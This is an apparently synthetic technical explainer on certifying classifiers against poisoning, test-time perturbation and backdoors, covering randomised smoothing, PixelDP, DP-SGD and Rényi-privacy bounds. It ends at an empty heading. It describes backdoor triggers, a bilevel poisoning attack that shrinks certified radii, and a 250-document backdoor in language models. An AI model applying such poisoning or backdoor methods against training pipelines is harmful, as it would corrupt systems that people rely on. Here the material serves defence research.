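# Certifying classifiers against poisoned training data and perturbed test inputs with DP-SGD and Gaussian noise at inference

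## Attacks on training data and test inputs, and what a certificate guarantees

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples and then assigns labels to new inputs. An adversary can interfere at either stage. Poisoning changes some of the training examples, a test-time perturbation (or evasion) slightly changes the input to be classified, and a backdoor attack does both in coordination. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same under every attack within stated limits. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) derived certificates that cover both stages at once. One of them combines Gaussian noise on the test input with DP-SGD, a training method originally developed for privacy that adds noise to the learning process.

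### Three attacks on one classifier

Suppose a company trains an image classifier on 50,000 pictures scraped from the web, each with one of ten labels, and nobody has checked most of them. Large datasets are often built this way. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of such attacks, cites the Open Images collection, which has roughly 9 million samples, many from unknown sources. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that an outsider can tamper with a dataset without breaking into any system, by putting corrupted data online and waiting for a harvesting bot to pick it up.

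In a pure poisoning attack, the adversary changes only the training set. The goal may be to lower overall accuracy or to make the classifier mislabel one chosen picture. The adversary does not need to mislabel any training data. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks that alter correctly labelled pictures too slightly for a person inspecting the data to notice, but enough to move the network's internal representation of them towards that of the target picture.

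In an evasion attack, the adversary leaves the training set alone and slightly changes the pixels of an image that the trained model would otherwise label correctly. The usual measure of the change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give the example that a perturbation of norm 1 could change one pixel by 255 (the full range on the usual 0 to 255 scale), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

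In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a trigger in the training data and shows it again at test time. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests a simple version that adds a white 3×3 square to the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures, chosen at random from outside a target class, and changes their labels to that class. It then tests each model on clean pictures and on pictures with the square. A successful backdoor barely changes the results on clean pictures, so ordinary testing misses it. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes poisoning, which changes the model's prediction for one particular image, from a backdoor, which changes it for any image with the patch.

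Such attacks can require far less than 5% of the data. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) controlled image models with up to 6,000 classes by poisoning 0.15% of the training set. The number of poisoned examples may also matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents were enough to plant a denial-of-service backdoor in language models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. These experiments tested one type of backdoor in text models, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to images, but the result is a good reason to state an attacker's budget as a number of records, where a record is one labelled example.

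### Robustness of training and prediction together

To treat the three attacks alike, regard training and prediction as a single function. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training set and x the test input. Then

J(D, x) = A(D)(x)

is the label that x receives from the model trained on D. Saxena and colleagues call J (R, ρ)-robust at (D, x) if

J(D′, x′) = J(D, x) for every D′ within distance R of D and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ.

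The certificate covers only poisoning when ρ = 0 and only evasion when R = 0. When both are above zero, it also covers backdoor attacks, in which the adversary can choose the poisons and the perturbation jointly.

For DP-SGD, the distance R between two training sets is the number of records added or removed. If an adversary uploads 100 new pictures, the distance is 100. If the adversary instead stamps and relabels 100 pictures already in the set, the distance is 200, because each replacement is a removal and an addition. In the running example, the 5% attack alters 2,500 pictures, so the distance is 5,000.

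The limit ρ also excludes some triggers. A white 3×3 square in the black corner of a greyscale picture changes nine pixels by the full range, a perturbation of norm 3. In a colour picture with three channels, the norm is about 5.2. A certificate with ρ = 0.5 therefore does not cover that square, only triggers that are fainter or blend into the background.

### What a certificate promises

Most defences come with no proof. Adversarial training was the most successful of these empirical defences when Cohen and colleagues wrote, but they observe that one can usually say only that a specific attack failed to change a prediction. Stronger attacks later broke many heuristic defences that had looked sound. Other defences have a theorem, but only about average performance over the test distribution. Rosenfeld (2020) explains in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to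 data poisoning attacks* that this does not help against a backdoor, because the adversary wants particular inputs misclassified and a bound on the average does not show whether a given input is one of them.

A pointwise certificate guarantees that the label for one prediction stays the same under the attacks it covers, but not that the label is correct. Rosenfeld notes that if a certified prediction is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack too. Rosenfeld considers this the right kind of guarantee for loan or parole decisions, where the worry is that someone tampered with the data to force an outcome.

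The certificate also applies when the tampering has already happened. Suppose the company's 50,000 training pictures include some poisoned ones, and it certifies a prediction using the data it holds. If the clean training set is within R of the company's set, and the clean test picture is within ρ of the one it received, both fall inside the certified region and would have produced the same label. The company has to assume a maximum number of poisoned pictures, but it doesn't have to know which ones they are.

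Methods of this type are conservative. They either prove that no attack within the limits exists or give no certificate, and they may give no certificate even when no such attack exists. The standard summary is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate at the given attack size. It cannot rise as R or ρ grows, and it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Rosenfeld reports that a version of his method that guards against flipped training labels reached 75% certified accuracy at telling handwritten 1s from 7s when an attacker could flip up to 4% of the labels, the level at which an undefended network did worse than guessing.

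### The smoothed classifier

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is very hard. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by adding randomness ahead of the network and reasoning about the randomness alone. It needs a randomised mechanism M, a procedure that maps an input X to a probability distribution over outputs z, and a fixed rule φ that turns each z into a class. The smoothed classifier g returns the most probable class:

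p_c(X) = Pr[φ(z) = c] with z drawn from M(X), and g(X) = the class c with the largest p_c(X).

In the original use, X is a picture, M adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_test to each pixel, z is the noisy picture, and φ is the trained network. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's label then does not change within an ℓ2 radius that grows with σ_test and with the top class's lead. Rosenfeld let the function include the whole training procedure, so X can also be a training set. M can then be a randomised training algorithm and z a trained model, which φ runs on a fixed test picture. Saxena and colleagues take X to be the pair (D, x) and draw a trained model and a noisy picture together. Because randomised training can give different labels on different runs, (R, ρ)-robustness in that setting is a property of g.

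The proofs all use the same idea. An attack changes X to X′ but does not change φ. If the distributions M(X) and M(X′) are close, any rule φ gives similar class probabilities under both. So if the gap between p1 and p2, the probabilities of the top two classes, is large enough, the attack cannot change which class is most probable.

Cohen and colleagues estimate p1 and p2 by sampling, because neither can be computed exactly for a neural network. They first use a small batch of draws (100 in their experiments) to guess the top class, then take n fresh draws and count the number k that fall in that class. Since k follows a binomial distribution, they can use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p1, which is the value p at which a count of k or more would occur with probability exactly α. The true p1 lies below this bound with probability at most α. They use one minus this bound as the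 upper bound on p2, which loosens the bound only slightly because the remaining probability tends to go to a single runner-up. If the lower bound on p1 is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

The certificate carries a small chance of error, α = 0.001 in most of their experiments, so published certified accuracies are estimates. The number of draws also limits how high the lower bound can go. Even if all n draws agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), which for α = 0.001 is 0.933 with 100 draws, 0.993 with 1,000 and 0.99993 with 100,000. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives 100,000 forward passes per input as the usual number, and offers both a sampling scheme that reaches a decision with fewer draws and a randomised Clopper–Pearson interval that yields strictly stronger certificates. Using 100,000 draws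 is practical for noisy images, and Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per small colour image. The limit on the bound starts to matter when each draw requires training a new model, because that many draws is no longer practical.

### Differential privacy as a limit on a poisoner

What remains is a training algorithm whose output distribution provably moves little when a few records change. Differential privacy supplies one. Call two datasets neighbours if one equals the other with a single record added or removed. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

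Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small additive slack δ. When ε and δ are both 0, the output does not depend on the data. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that practitioners typically accept ε up to 10 for deep learning, compared with less than 1 for simple database queries.

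Differential privacy was defined to limit what a spy who sees the output can infer about whether a certain record was in the data. The same inequality limits how far a poisoner who controls that record can steer the output. Suppose training produces a model that labels a test picture "ship" with probability 0.9, so the probability of a label other than "ship" is 0.1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, adding or removing one record can raise that probability to at most e^0.5 × 0.1 + 10⁻⁵, about 0.165. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so "ship" remains the majority label whatever the record contains.

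Goldblum and colleagues warn that when many users send model updates to a central server, privacy noise can help attackers by masking what they submit. This warning applies to systems that rely on screening contributions, and it does not weaken the inequality.

### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version of DP-SGD that the certificates use. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the error) and moves the weights a small step in that direction. DP-SGD changes how each record contributes to that step.

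1. Poisson sampling. Each record enters the batch independently with probability γ. For an expected batch of 128 out of 50,000 pictures, the setting Saxena and colleagues use for one dataset, γ = 0.00256. If 100 of the pictures are poisons, about 77% of the steps contain none of them.
2. Clipping. The algorithm computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖₂/C). Gradients shorter than C stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C. A stamped and mislabelled picture may well produce a huge gradient, but it cannot push harder than C. Clipping the average of the batch, as is common outside privacy work, would not limit single records in this way.
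3. Noise. The algorithm sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ_train in every coordinate. One record shifts the sum by at most C, so only the noise multiplier σ_train determines how well the noise hides it. Saxena and colleagues set σ_train = 3 and C = 1.
4. Update. The algorithm divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

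Training repeats these steps T times. The analysis depends on the independent sampling in the first step, but Abadi and colleagues mention that practical code instead shuffles the data and splits it into batches for efficiency.

Each step reveals a little about each record, and the value of ε for the whole run depends heavily on how one adds up the T contributions. For a run with γ = 0.01, σ_train = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem available to Abadi and colleagues gave ε ≈ 9.34, while their own accounting method gave 1.26. In the "ship" example, ε = 1.26 keeps the probability of another label below 36% after one change, so the prediction stands. At ε = 9.34, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Even if 100,000 trained models had all agreed on "ship", the bound at this ε would still allow another label a probability of about 79%. A single pair (ε, δ) is one point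 on a curve called the privacy profile, and a certificate that uses the whole curve can be stronger still.

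## Gaussian noise at inference alone

### Pixels as database records

The privacy inequality that limits a poisoner can also limit an attacker who alters the test picture. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, were the first to use it this way. Their method, PixelDP, treats a single picture as the database and its pixels as the records. Two pictures are neighbours if their ℓ2 distance is at most L, the attack size that the defender wants to certify. A network that adds noise to the picture before classifying it is then a randomised mechanism. If it is (ε, δ)-differentially private for these neighbours, an attack of size L can lower the top class's probability to (p1 − δ)/e^ε at worst, and raise the runner-up's to e^ε·p2 + δ. The label therefore stays the same if

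p1 > e^(2ε)·p2 + (1 + e^ε)·δ.

Gaussian noise with σ_test = L·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε provides this level of privacy for ε up to 1. The defender can fix σ_test and search for the largest L that satisfies the condition.

Any computation on a differentially private output keeps the guarantee, so the part of the network after the noise can have any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore put the noise into a small separate network in front of a pre-trained ImageNet model. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and no earlier certified defence had worked on it. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour training pictures in ten classes), PixelDP certified 60% of test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 9.2 on CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.1 is small, equivalent to changing a single colour value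 by about 25 brightness levels.

### The worst classifier is a half-space

The smoothed classifier is always more robust than PixelDP's bound indicates. Cohen and colleagues dropped differential privacy from the analysis and solved for the worst case exactly.

Suppose the attacker adds a vector v of length ρ to the picture x, so the noisy pictures scatter around x + v instead of x. The defender knows only that the network assigns at least a share p1 of the noisy pictures around x to the top class. From this, the defender needs to find the smallest share the network could assign to that class around x + v.

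For any noisy picture z, divide its probability density after the attack by its density before. The ratio is

exp((v·(z − x) − ρ²/2) / σ_test²).

The ratio depends on z only through v·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Pictures far along that direction become more likely, and those on the opposite side become less likely. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, the top class loses the most if the network assigns it exactly the pictures with the lowest ratios. Any other network with the same p1 replaces some of these with pictures that have higher ratios, which leaves the top class with a larger share after the attack. Because the ratio rises steadily with v·(z − x), the pictures with the lowest ratios fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v, so the worst classifier assigns the top class a half-space.

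This reduces the problem to one dimension. Let t = v·(z − x)/(ρσ_test), and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Before the attack, t is standard normal, so the half-space t ≤ Φ⁻¹(p1) has probability p1. The attack moves the mean of t to ρ/σ_test, and the probability of the half-space falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ρ/σ_test).

For the runner-up, the worst case is a half-space on the far side, whose probability rises from p2 to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p2) + ρ/σ_test). The top class stays ahead as long as the first value exceeds the second, which means

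ρ < (σ_test/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

If σ_test = 0.25, p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.05, then Φ⁻¹(p1) = 1.645 and Φ⁻¹(p2) = −1.645, so the certified radius is 0.125 × 3.29, or about 0.41. A perturbation of norm 0.3 could cut the top class's share from 95% to 67% at worst, which leaves the label unchanged. A perturbation of norm 0.5 could cut it to 36%, which could change the label. For the same probabilities and noise, PixelDP's bound certifies a radius of only 0.12.

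Certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the network than p1 and p2. For any perturbation longer than the radius, Cohen and colleagues use the two half-spaces to construct a classifier that has the same p1 and p2 but whose smoothed label changes under that perturbation. Real networks are rarely that vulnerable. Cohen and colleagues also give an example in which the smoothed label is the same everywhere, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero. The half-space bounds remain standard, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), a paper on certificates that require less computation, still starts from them.

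### From sampled votes to a radius

In practice, p1 is the lower bound from the sampling procedure described earlier and p2 is one minus that bound, so the radius simplifies to σ_test·Φ⁻¹(p1). The bound is slightly below the observed frequency of the top class, which has to be roughly 95.7% for the bound to reach 0.95 with 10,000 draws and α = 0.001.

The number of draws, n, limits this bound and so caps the radius at σ_test·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With σ_test = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the cap is 0.38 for 100 draws, 0.80 for 10,000 and 0.95 for 100,000. Certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero at the cap, and a tenfold increase in draws raises the cap only slightly.

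Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a picture with 100,000 noise draws, but 0.15 seconds to predict its label with 100. Prediction abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of the pictures. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the top class barely ahead. The certificate guarantees that the true smoothed label is unchanged, but the defender's sample may be too small to identify it.

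Sampling is still the standard method. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second model to estimate the radius, uses Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure as its baseline, with 500 to 10,000 draws. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the draws with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. This method is less general than sampling, which needs no approximation of the network.

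### Why the network trains on noisy pictures

The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network recognises noisy pictures. A network trained only on clean pictures does not, because the noise moves a picture far from anything in its training set. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so noise with σ_test = 0.25 typically moves it a distance of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14, which is more than thirty times the radius of 0.41 in the example. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

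The usual remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to each training picture and keep its label. Cohen and colleagues show that minimising cross-entropy loss on these pictures approximately maximises the probability that noisy copies receive the correct label. Certified accuracy was highest when the training noise matched σ_test, and too little training noise lowered it more than too much did. *CEAR* (2026) instead varies the noise level while training an ensemble. This made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the radius grew on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

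The noise added to training images is meant to improve accuracy and certifies nothing about the training set, although a different construction uses such noise to certify against poisoning. To combine inference noise with DP-SGD, a defender also needs a privately trained model that stays accurate on noisy images.

The defender can also add noise to the test picture, clean it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) and then classify the result. The certificate still holds because it applies to any function of the noisy picture, including a diffusion model followed by a classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misjudges the noise, so the cleaned pictures differ from those the classifier learned from. They search for noise that makes the cleaned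 picture hardest to classify, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting pictures.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia and colleagues report 74% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019. On CIFAR-10, the newer method certifies 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0, compared with 43% and 22% in 2019. These gains are large, but it is less certain that the method improves on the best earlier results. The new ImageNet figures come from 100 test images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is larger than its six-point lead over the best earlier denoising result. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, an adversarial training method from 2019 scores slightly higher, at 63.4%.

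No single noise level gives the best certified accuracy at every radius. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pre-trained denoising classifier and 10,000 noise samples per image. The table gives their results in per cent.

| σ_test | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
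| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros are largely due to the sampling cap. With σ_test = 0.25 and 10,000 draws, no picture can have a certified radius above 0.80.

Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to choose the noise level σ_test for each picture. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which this choice stays the same and the radius within which the label does. They proved the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After fine-tuning, their classifier certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5 and 3.1% at radius 2.5. It covers a wider range of radii than a classifier with low fixed noise, but it does not beat the best fixed level at each radius. At radius 0.5, a fixed level of 0.25 certifies 57.0%. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per picture instead of 14.1.

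### When the model itself is poisoned

Everything so far assumes a network that has already been trained. The proof compares the same φ on two distributions of noisy images, and p1 and p2 are properties of that φ. If an adversary has changed the training data, the certificate remains valid for the poisoned model, but it is not evidence that a model trained on clean data would have predicted the same label. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) states that PixelDP, despite its name, does not make training differentially private.

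A backdoored model's wrong prediction can still be certified. Suppose the poisoned model has learned to predict "ship" whenever it sees a white 3×3 square, and the test picture contains the square. Noise with σ_test = 0.25 hardly hides the square, because its norm of 3 in greyscale is twelve standard deviations of the noise along that direction. If the model predicts "ship" on 99% of the noisy copies, the formula certifies "ship" within a radius of 0.58. The clean picture is at distance 3, well outside that radius.

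Poisoning can also shrink the radii of clean test pictures. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed to do this. The attacker picks one class and changes its training pictures too slightly for a person to notice, without changing their labels. On CIFAR-10, no colour value changes by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

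The attacker finds these changes by solving two nested optimisation problems. The inner one simulates the victim training a network on the poisoned data with Gaussian noise. The outer one adjusts the poisoned pictures to minimise the resulting model's average certified radius on held-out pictures of the chosen class. The certified radius depends on counted votes and has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth version that averages the network's class probabilities.

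Mehra and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on the poisoned data and certified 500 test images of the chosen class, averaging over five random initialisations. For the CIFAR-10 class "ship" at σ_test = 0.25, the average certified radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly fell from 86% to 27%. At σ_test = 0.5, the radius fell from 0.63 to 0.22. For the handwritten digit 8 at σ_test = 0.25, it fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Two more elaborate training methods reduced the damage, but the radius still fell by more than a third. On ships at σ_test = 0.25, it fell from 0.59 to 0.38 with MACER, which maximises the certified radius directly, and from 0.50 to 0.27 with SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples.

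The certificates were accurate, and their smaller radii reflected a real loss of robustness. Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed ship classifier directly and found that poisoning had reduced the average perturbation needed to change its label from 1.75 to 0.13.

Training with noise stops some poisoning. An attack that Mehra and colleagues optimised against ordinary training cut accuracy on the chosen CIFAR-10 class from 93% to below 1%, but the same poisoned pictures only lowered the accuracy of a network trained with noise from 88.8% to 88.4%. An attacker who anticipates the noise removes that protection. The poisoned pictures also worked against training methods other than the one the attacker had assumed.

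This attack needs broad access to the training data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of ships, and an adversary who alters all of them reaches a distance of 10,000, twice that of the 5% backdoor in the running example. Mehra and colleagues did not try ImageNet because the nested optimisation needed too much computation. There seems to be no direct successor that targets the newer denoising classifiers. Those classifiers give a poisoner more places to interfere, because their certificates take both the classifier and the diffusion model as given, and each has its own training data.

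## DP-SGD alone: certificates from (ε, δ) and Rényi privacy bounds

Certifying a prediction against poisoning requires randomness in training, which DP-SGD provides. The privacy inequality limits the effect of a single record, but a poisoner usually controls more than one. A useful certificate therefore needs group privacy, which bounds the effect of changing R records. The certificate's strength depends largely on how much the bound loosens between one record and R.

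### A limit on what the attacker can gain

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, represent the attacker's goal as a cost C(θ), which is low when the trained model θ does what the attacker wants. The cost could be the squared distance between θ and the attacker's target model, or the loss on test images with labels chosen by the attacker. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm but not the random noise that will be used in training, and so can only try to minimise the expected cost J(D) = E[C(M(D))].

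Suppose that training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0 and that C is never negative. Then no attacker who turns D into D′ by changing R records can push the expected cost below e^(−Rε)·J(D). The proof starts with a single change. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its tail probabilities, and the privacy inequality applies to each of these:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da ≤ ∫₀^∞ e^ε · Pr[C(M(D′)) > a] da = e^ε · J(D′).

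So after one change, J is still at least e^(−ε)·J(D). Any attack on R records makes R single changes in sequence, each of which divides J by at most e^ε.

So an attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by τ must change at least ⌈(1/ε) ln τ⌉ records. Dividing the cost by ten takes at least 24 changes when ε = 0.1 and at least 231 when ε = 0.01. With ε = 1.26, as in the DP-SGD run described earlier, the minimum would be two, even if δ were zero. Ma and colleagues count an altered record as one change, but it counts as two if distance is measured in additions and removals.

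DP-SGD has a positive δ, which weakens the result. If the cost never exceeds C̄, one change leaves at least e^(−ε)·(J(D) − C̄δ), and repeating this R times gives

J(D′) ≥ e^(−Rε)·(J(D) + c) − c, where c = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1).

This bound reaches zero after finitely many changes, for example after 22 when the maximum cost is 1, the clean cost is 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Setting δ = 0 would make little difference here, since the bound would still have fallen to 0.000015 after 22 changes.

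Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner, using stochastic gradient descent to choose the poisoned records. The attacks succeeded with enough poisoned records, but never did as much damage as the theorem allows. Private training may resist poisoning better than the theorem guarantees, or a stronger attack may exist.

### From expected cost to one prediction

A bound on expected cost can hold even when a single prediction fails. Suppose a private learner labels 90% of 1,000 test pictures correctly on average, and Rε = 0.1. If the attacker's cost is this average accuracy, which the attacker wants to lower, the theorem guarantees that it stays above 81%. An attacker who wants one particular picture misclassified needs to lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which the bound allows.

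The cost can instead refer to that one picture, with C(θ) equal to 1 if the model θ labels it "ship" and 0 otherwise. Then J(D) is the probability that training produces a model that predicts "ship", and the theorem limits how far poisoning can lower that probability. The defender still needs an upper limit on the probability of every other class, and a classifier that depends on these probabilities, because a single trained model can always be wrong by chance.

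The smoothed classifier meets the second need. The defender trains many models independently on the same data and returns the label that most of them give. Each model's label inherits the privacy guarantee of its training. If training is ε-private with δ = 0, then after R changes the top class keeps a probability of at least e^(−Rε)·p1, while the runner-up has at most e^(Rε)·p2. The prediction therefore stands if

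p1 > e^(2Rε)·p2, or equivalently R < ln(p1/p2)/(2ε).

For p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this certifies 10 changes. The condition is simple but certifies fewer changes than it could. Applying the privacy inequality to all the other labels together bounds their joint probability by e^(Rε)·(1 − p1). As long as this bound stays below one half, "ship" keeps its majority, which in the example holds for up to 16 changes. Both bounds follow from the same privacy guarantee, and a certificate that uses only one of them loses some of the robustness that the noise provides.

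### Dishonest users in federated learning

Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, applied this reasoning to federated learning, with an attacker who is one of the participants. In each round, a server sends the current shared model to some of the users, who train it on their own data and return only the changes. To make this private, the server clips each user's contribution to a fixed maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum, much as DP-SGD does with single records.

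Neighbouring datasets differ in all of one user's data under user-level privacy, and in one record under instance-level privacy. User-level privacy gives the stronger certificate because R is then the number of dishonest users, who may falsify all their data and also tamper with the model updates they send back.

For groups, Xie and colleagues use the standard conversion. An (ε, δ)-private mechanism is (Rε, δ_R)-private for datasets that differ in R users or records, with δ_R = δ·(e^(Rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Putting these two values into the condition that PixelDP uses for test pictures gives

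R < (1/(2ε))·ln((p1 + c)/(p2 + c)), with c = δ/(e^ε − 1).

This is the condition for pure privacy with a small correction for δ. It certifies very little for a realistic DP-SGD run. The earlier run had ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If 1,000 trained models all agree, the lower bound on p1 is 0.993, and the condition certifies one change, or three if the defender bounds the combined probability of all other labels. Even with p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, it could certify at most four.

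More noise lowers ε but also makes the models worse. Suppose p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.05 at ε = 0.1, which certifies 14 changes if δ is negligible. If halving ε reduces accuracy so much that p1 falls to 0.5 and p2 rises to 0.3, only five changes are certified. In experiments by Xie and colleagues on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of tweets, moderately strong privacy increased the number of attackers that a prediction could withstand, but very strong privacy reduced it again. The guaranteed lower bound on the attacker's expected cost, which they adapted from Ma and colleagues, rose with every increase in privacy. The number of tolerable attackers also fell when users' data differed more from one another, because the shared model was then less accurate.

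### Rényi privacy and the outcomes guarantee

Part of the weakness comes from summarising a whole training run by one pair (ε, δ). Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, keeps more information. For two distributions with densities p and q, the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 (the usual symbol is α) is

D_λ(P‖Q) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln ∫ q(z)·(p(z)/q(z))^λ dz.

The Rényi divergence of order λ between distributions P and Q averages a power of their likelihood ratio, and a higher order gives more weight to rare outputs that are much more likely under P than under Q. A mechanism is (λ, ε)-Rényi private if the divergence of order λ between its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets is at most ε. This ε is not the one in (ε, δ)-privacy. At each order, the bounds for the separate steps of DP-SGD add up, so the bound for T identical steps is T times the bound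 for one. The defender can compute the total at many orders and use whichever is best.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, built certificates for single predictions on this basis. They define an "outcomes guarantee", which covers several kinds of privacy at once. Training has this guarantee for R changes if a strictly increasing function K satisfies

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ K(Pr[M(D′) ∈ S])

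for every set S of possible models and all datasets D and D′ within distance R. For (ε, δ)-privacy, K(x) = e^ε·x + δ. For Rényi privacy, Hölder's inequality gives

K(x) = (e^ε·x)^((λ−1)/λ).

D and D′ can swap roles, so K also limits how far a probability can fall. After R changes the top class has at least K⁻¹(p1) and any other class at most K(p2), and the prediction stands if K⁻¹(p1) > K(p2). In the Rényi case this means

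e^(−ε)·p1^(λ/(λ−1)) > (e^ε·p2)^((λ−1)/λ).

Suppose the Rényi divergence of order 10 is at most 0.5 for R changes, with p1 = 0.95 and p2 = 0.05. The top class then has a probability of at least 57% and the runner-up at most 11%, so the certificate covers all R changes. Using a different order for each bound can strengthen the certificate.

Liu and colleagues combine the trained models in two ways. In the voting version, each model casts one vote for a label, as before. The score version averages the models' confidence scores for each class and returns the class with the highest average. Liu and colleagues prove that the same functions K bound the change in these averages.

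### The published radii

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 small convolutional networks on all of MNIST and another 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 models per setting, each on 10,000 pictures, using either a simple network or ResNet-18, a deeper standard network. All runs used an expected batch size of 128. In the main comparisons, the noise multiplier was 0.2 for ResNet-18 and 3 for the other networks.

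They compared the results with two defences that also use voting. Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, and Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) trains one model on each of several disjoint parts. The table gives the median and maximum number of certified changes that Liu and colleagues reported over the test images.

| Data and network | Rényi, votes | Rényi, scores | (ε, δ), votes | Bagging | DPA |
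|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 127 / 147 | 94 / 193 | 35 / 44 | 80 / 80 | 118 / 125 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89 / 147 | 54 / 184 | 23 / 44 | 57 / 80 | – |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 0 / 10 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 / 13 | 3 / 17 | 0 / 2 | 4 / 8 | 4 / 7 |

On Fashion-MNIST the Rényi voting version also reported 52% certified accuracy at 80 changes, while no competing defence exceeded 27%.

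In their abstract, Liu and colleagues claim guarantees "more than twice as large" as those of earlier certificates. This is true of the maximum radius on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the maximum rose by only 54%, from 125 to 193. With ResNet-18, the certified radius for a typical image was slightly smaller than under bagging or DPA. No single version achieved all the gains, since voting gave higher medians and averaging scores gave higher maxima. Liu and colleagues also retrained the competing defences with their own networks, and they acknowledge that this made bagging and DPA perform differently than in the original papers.

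### The error in the group-privacy theorem

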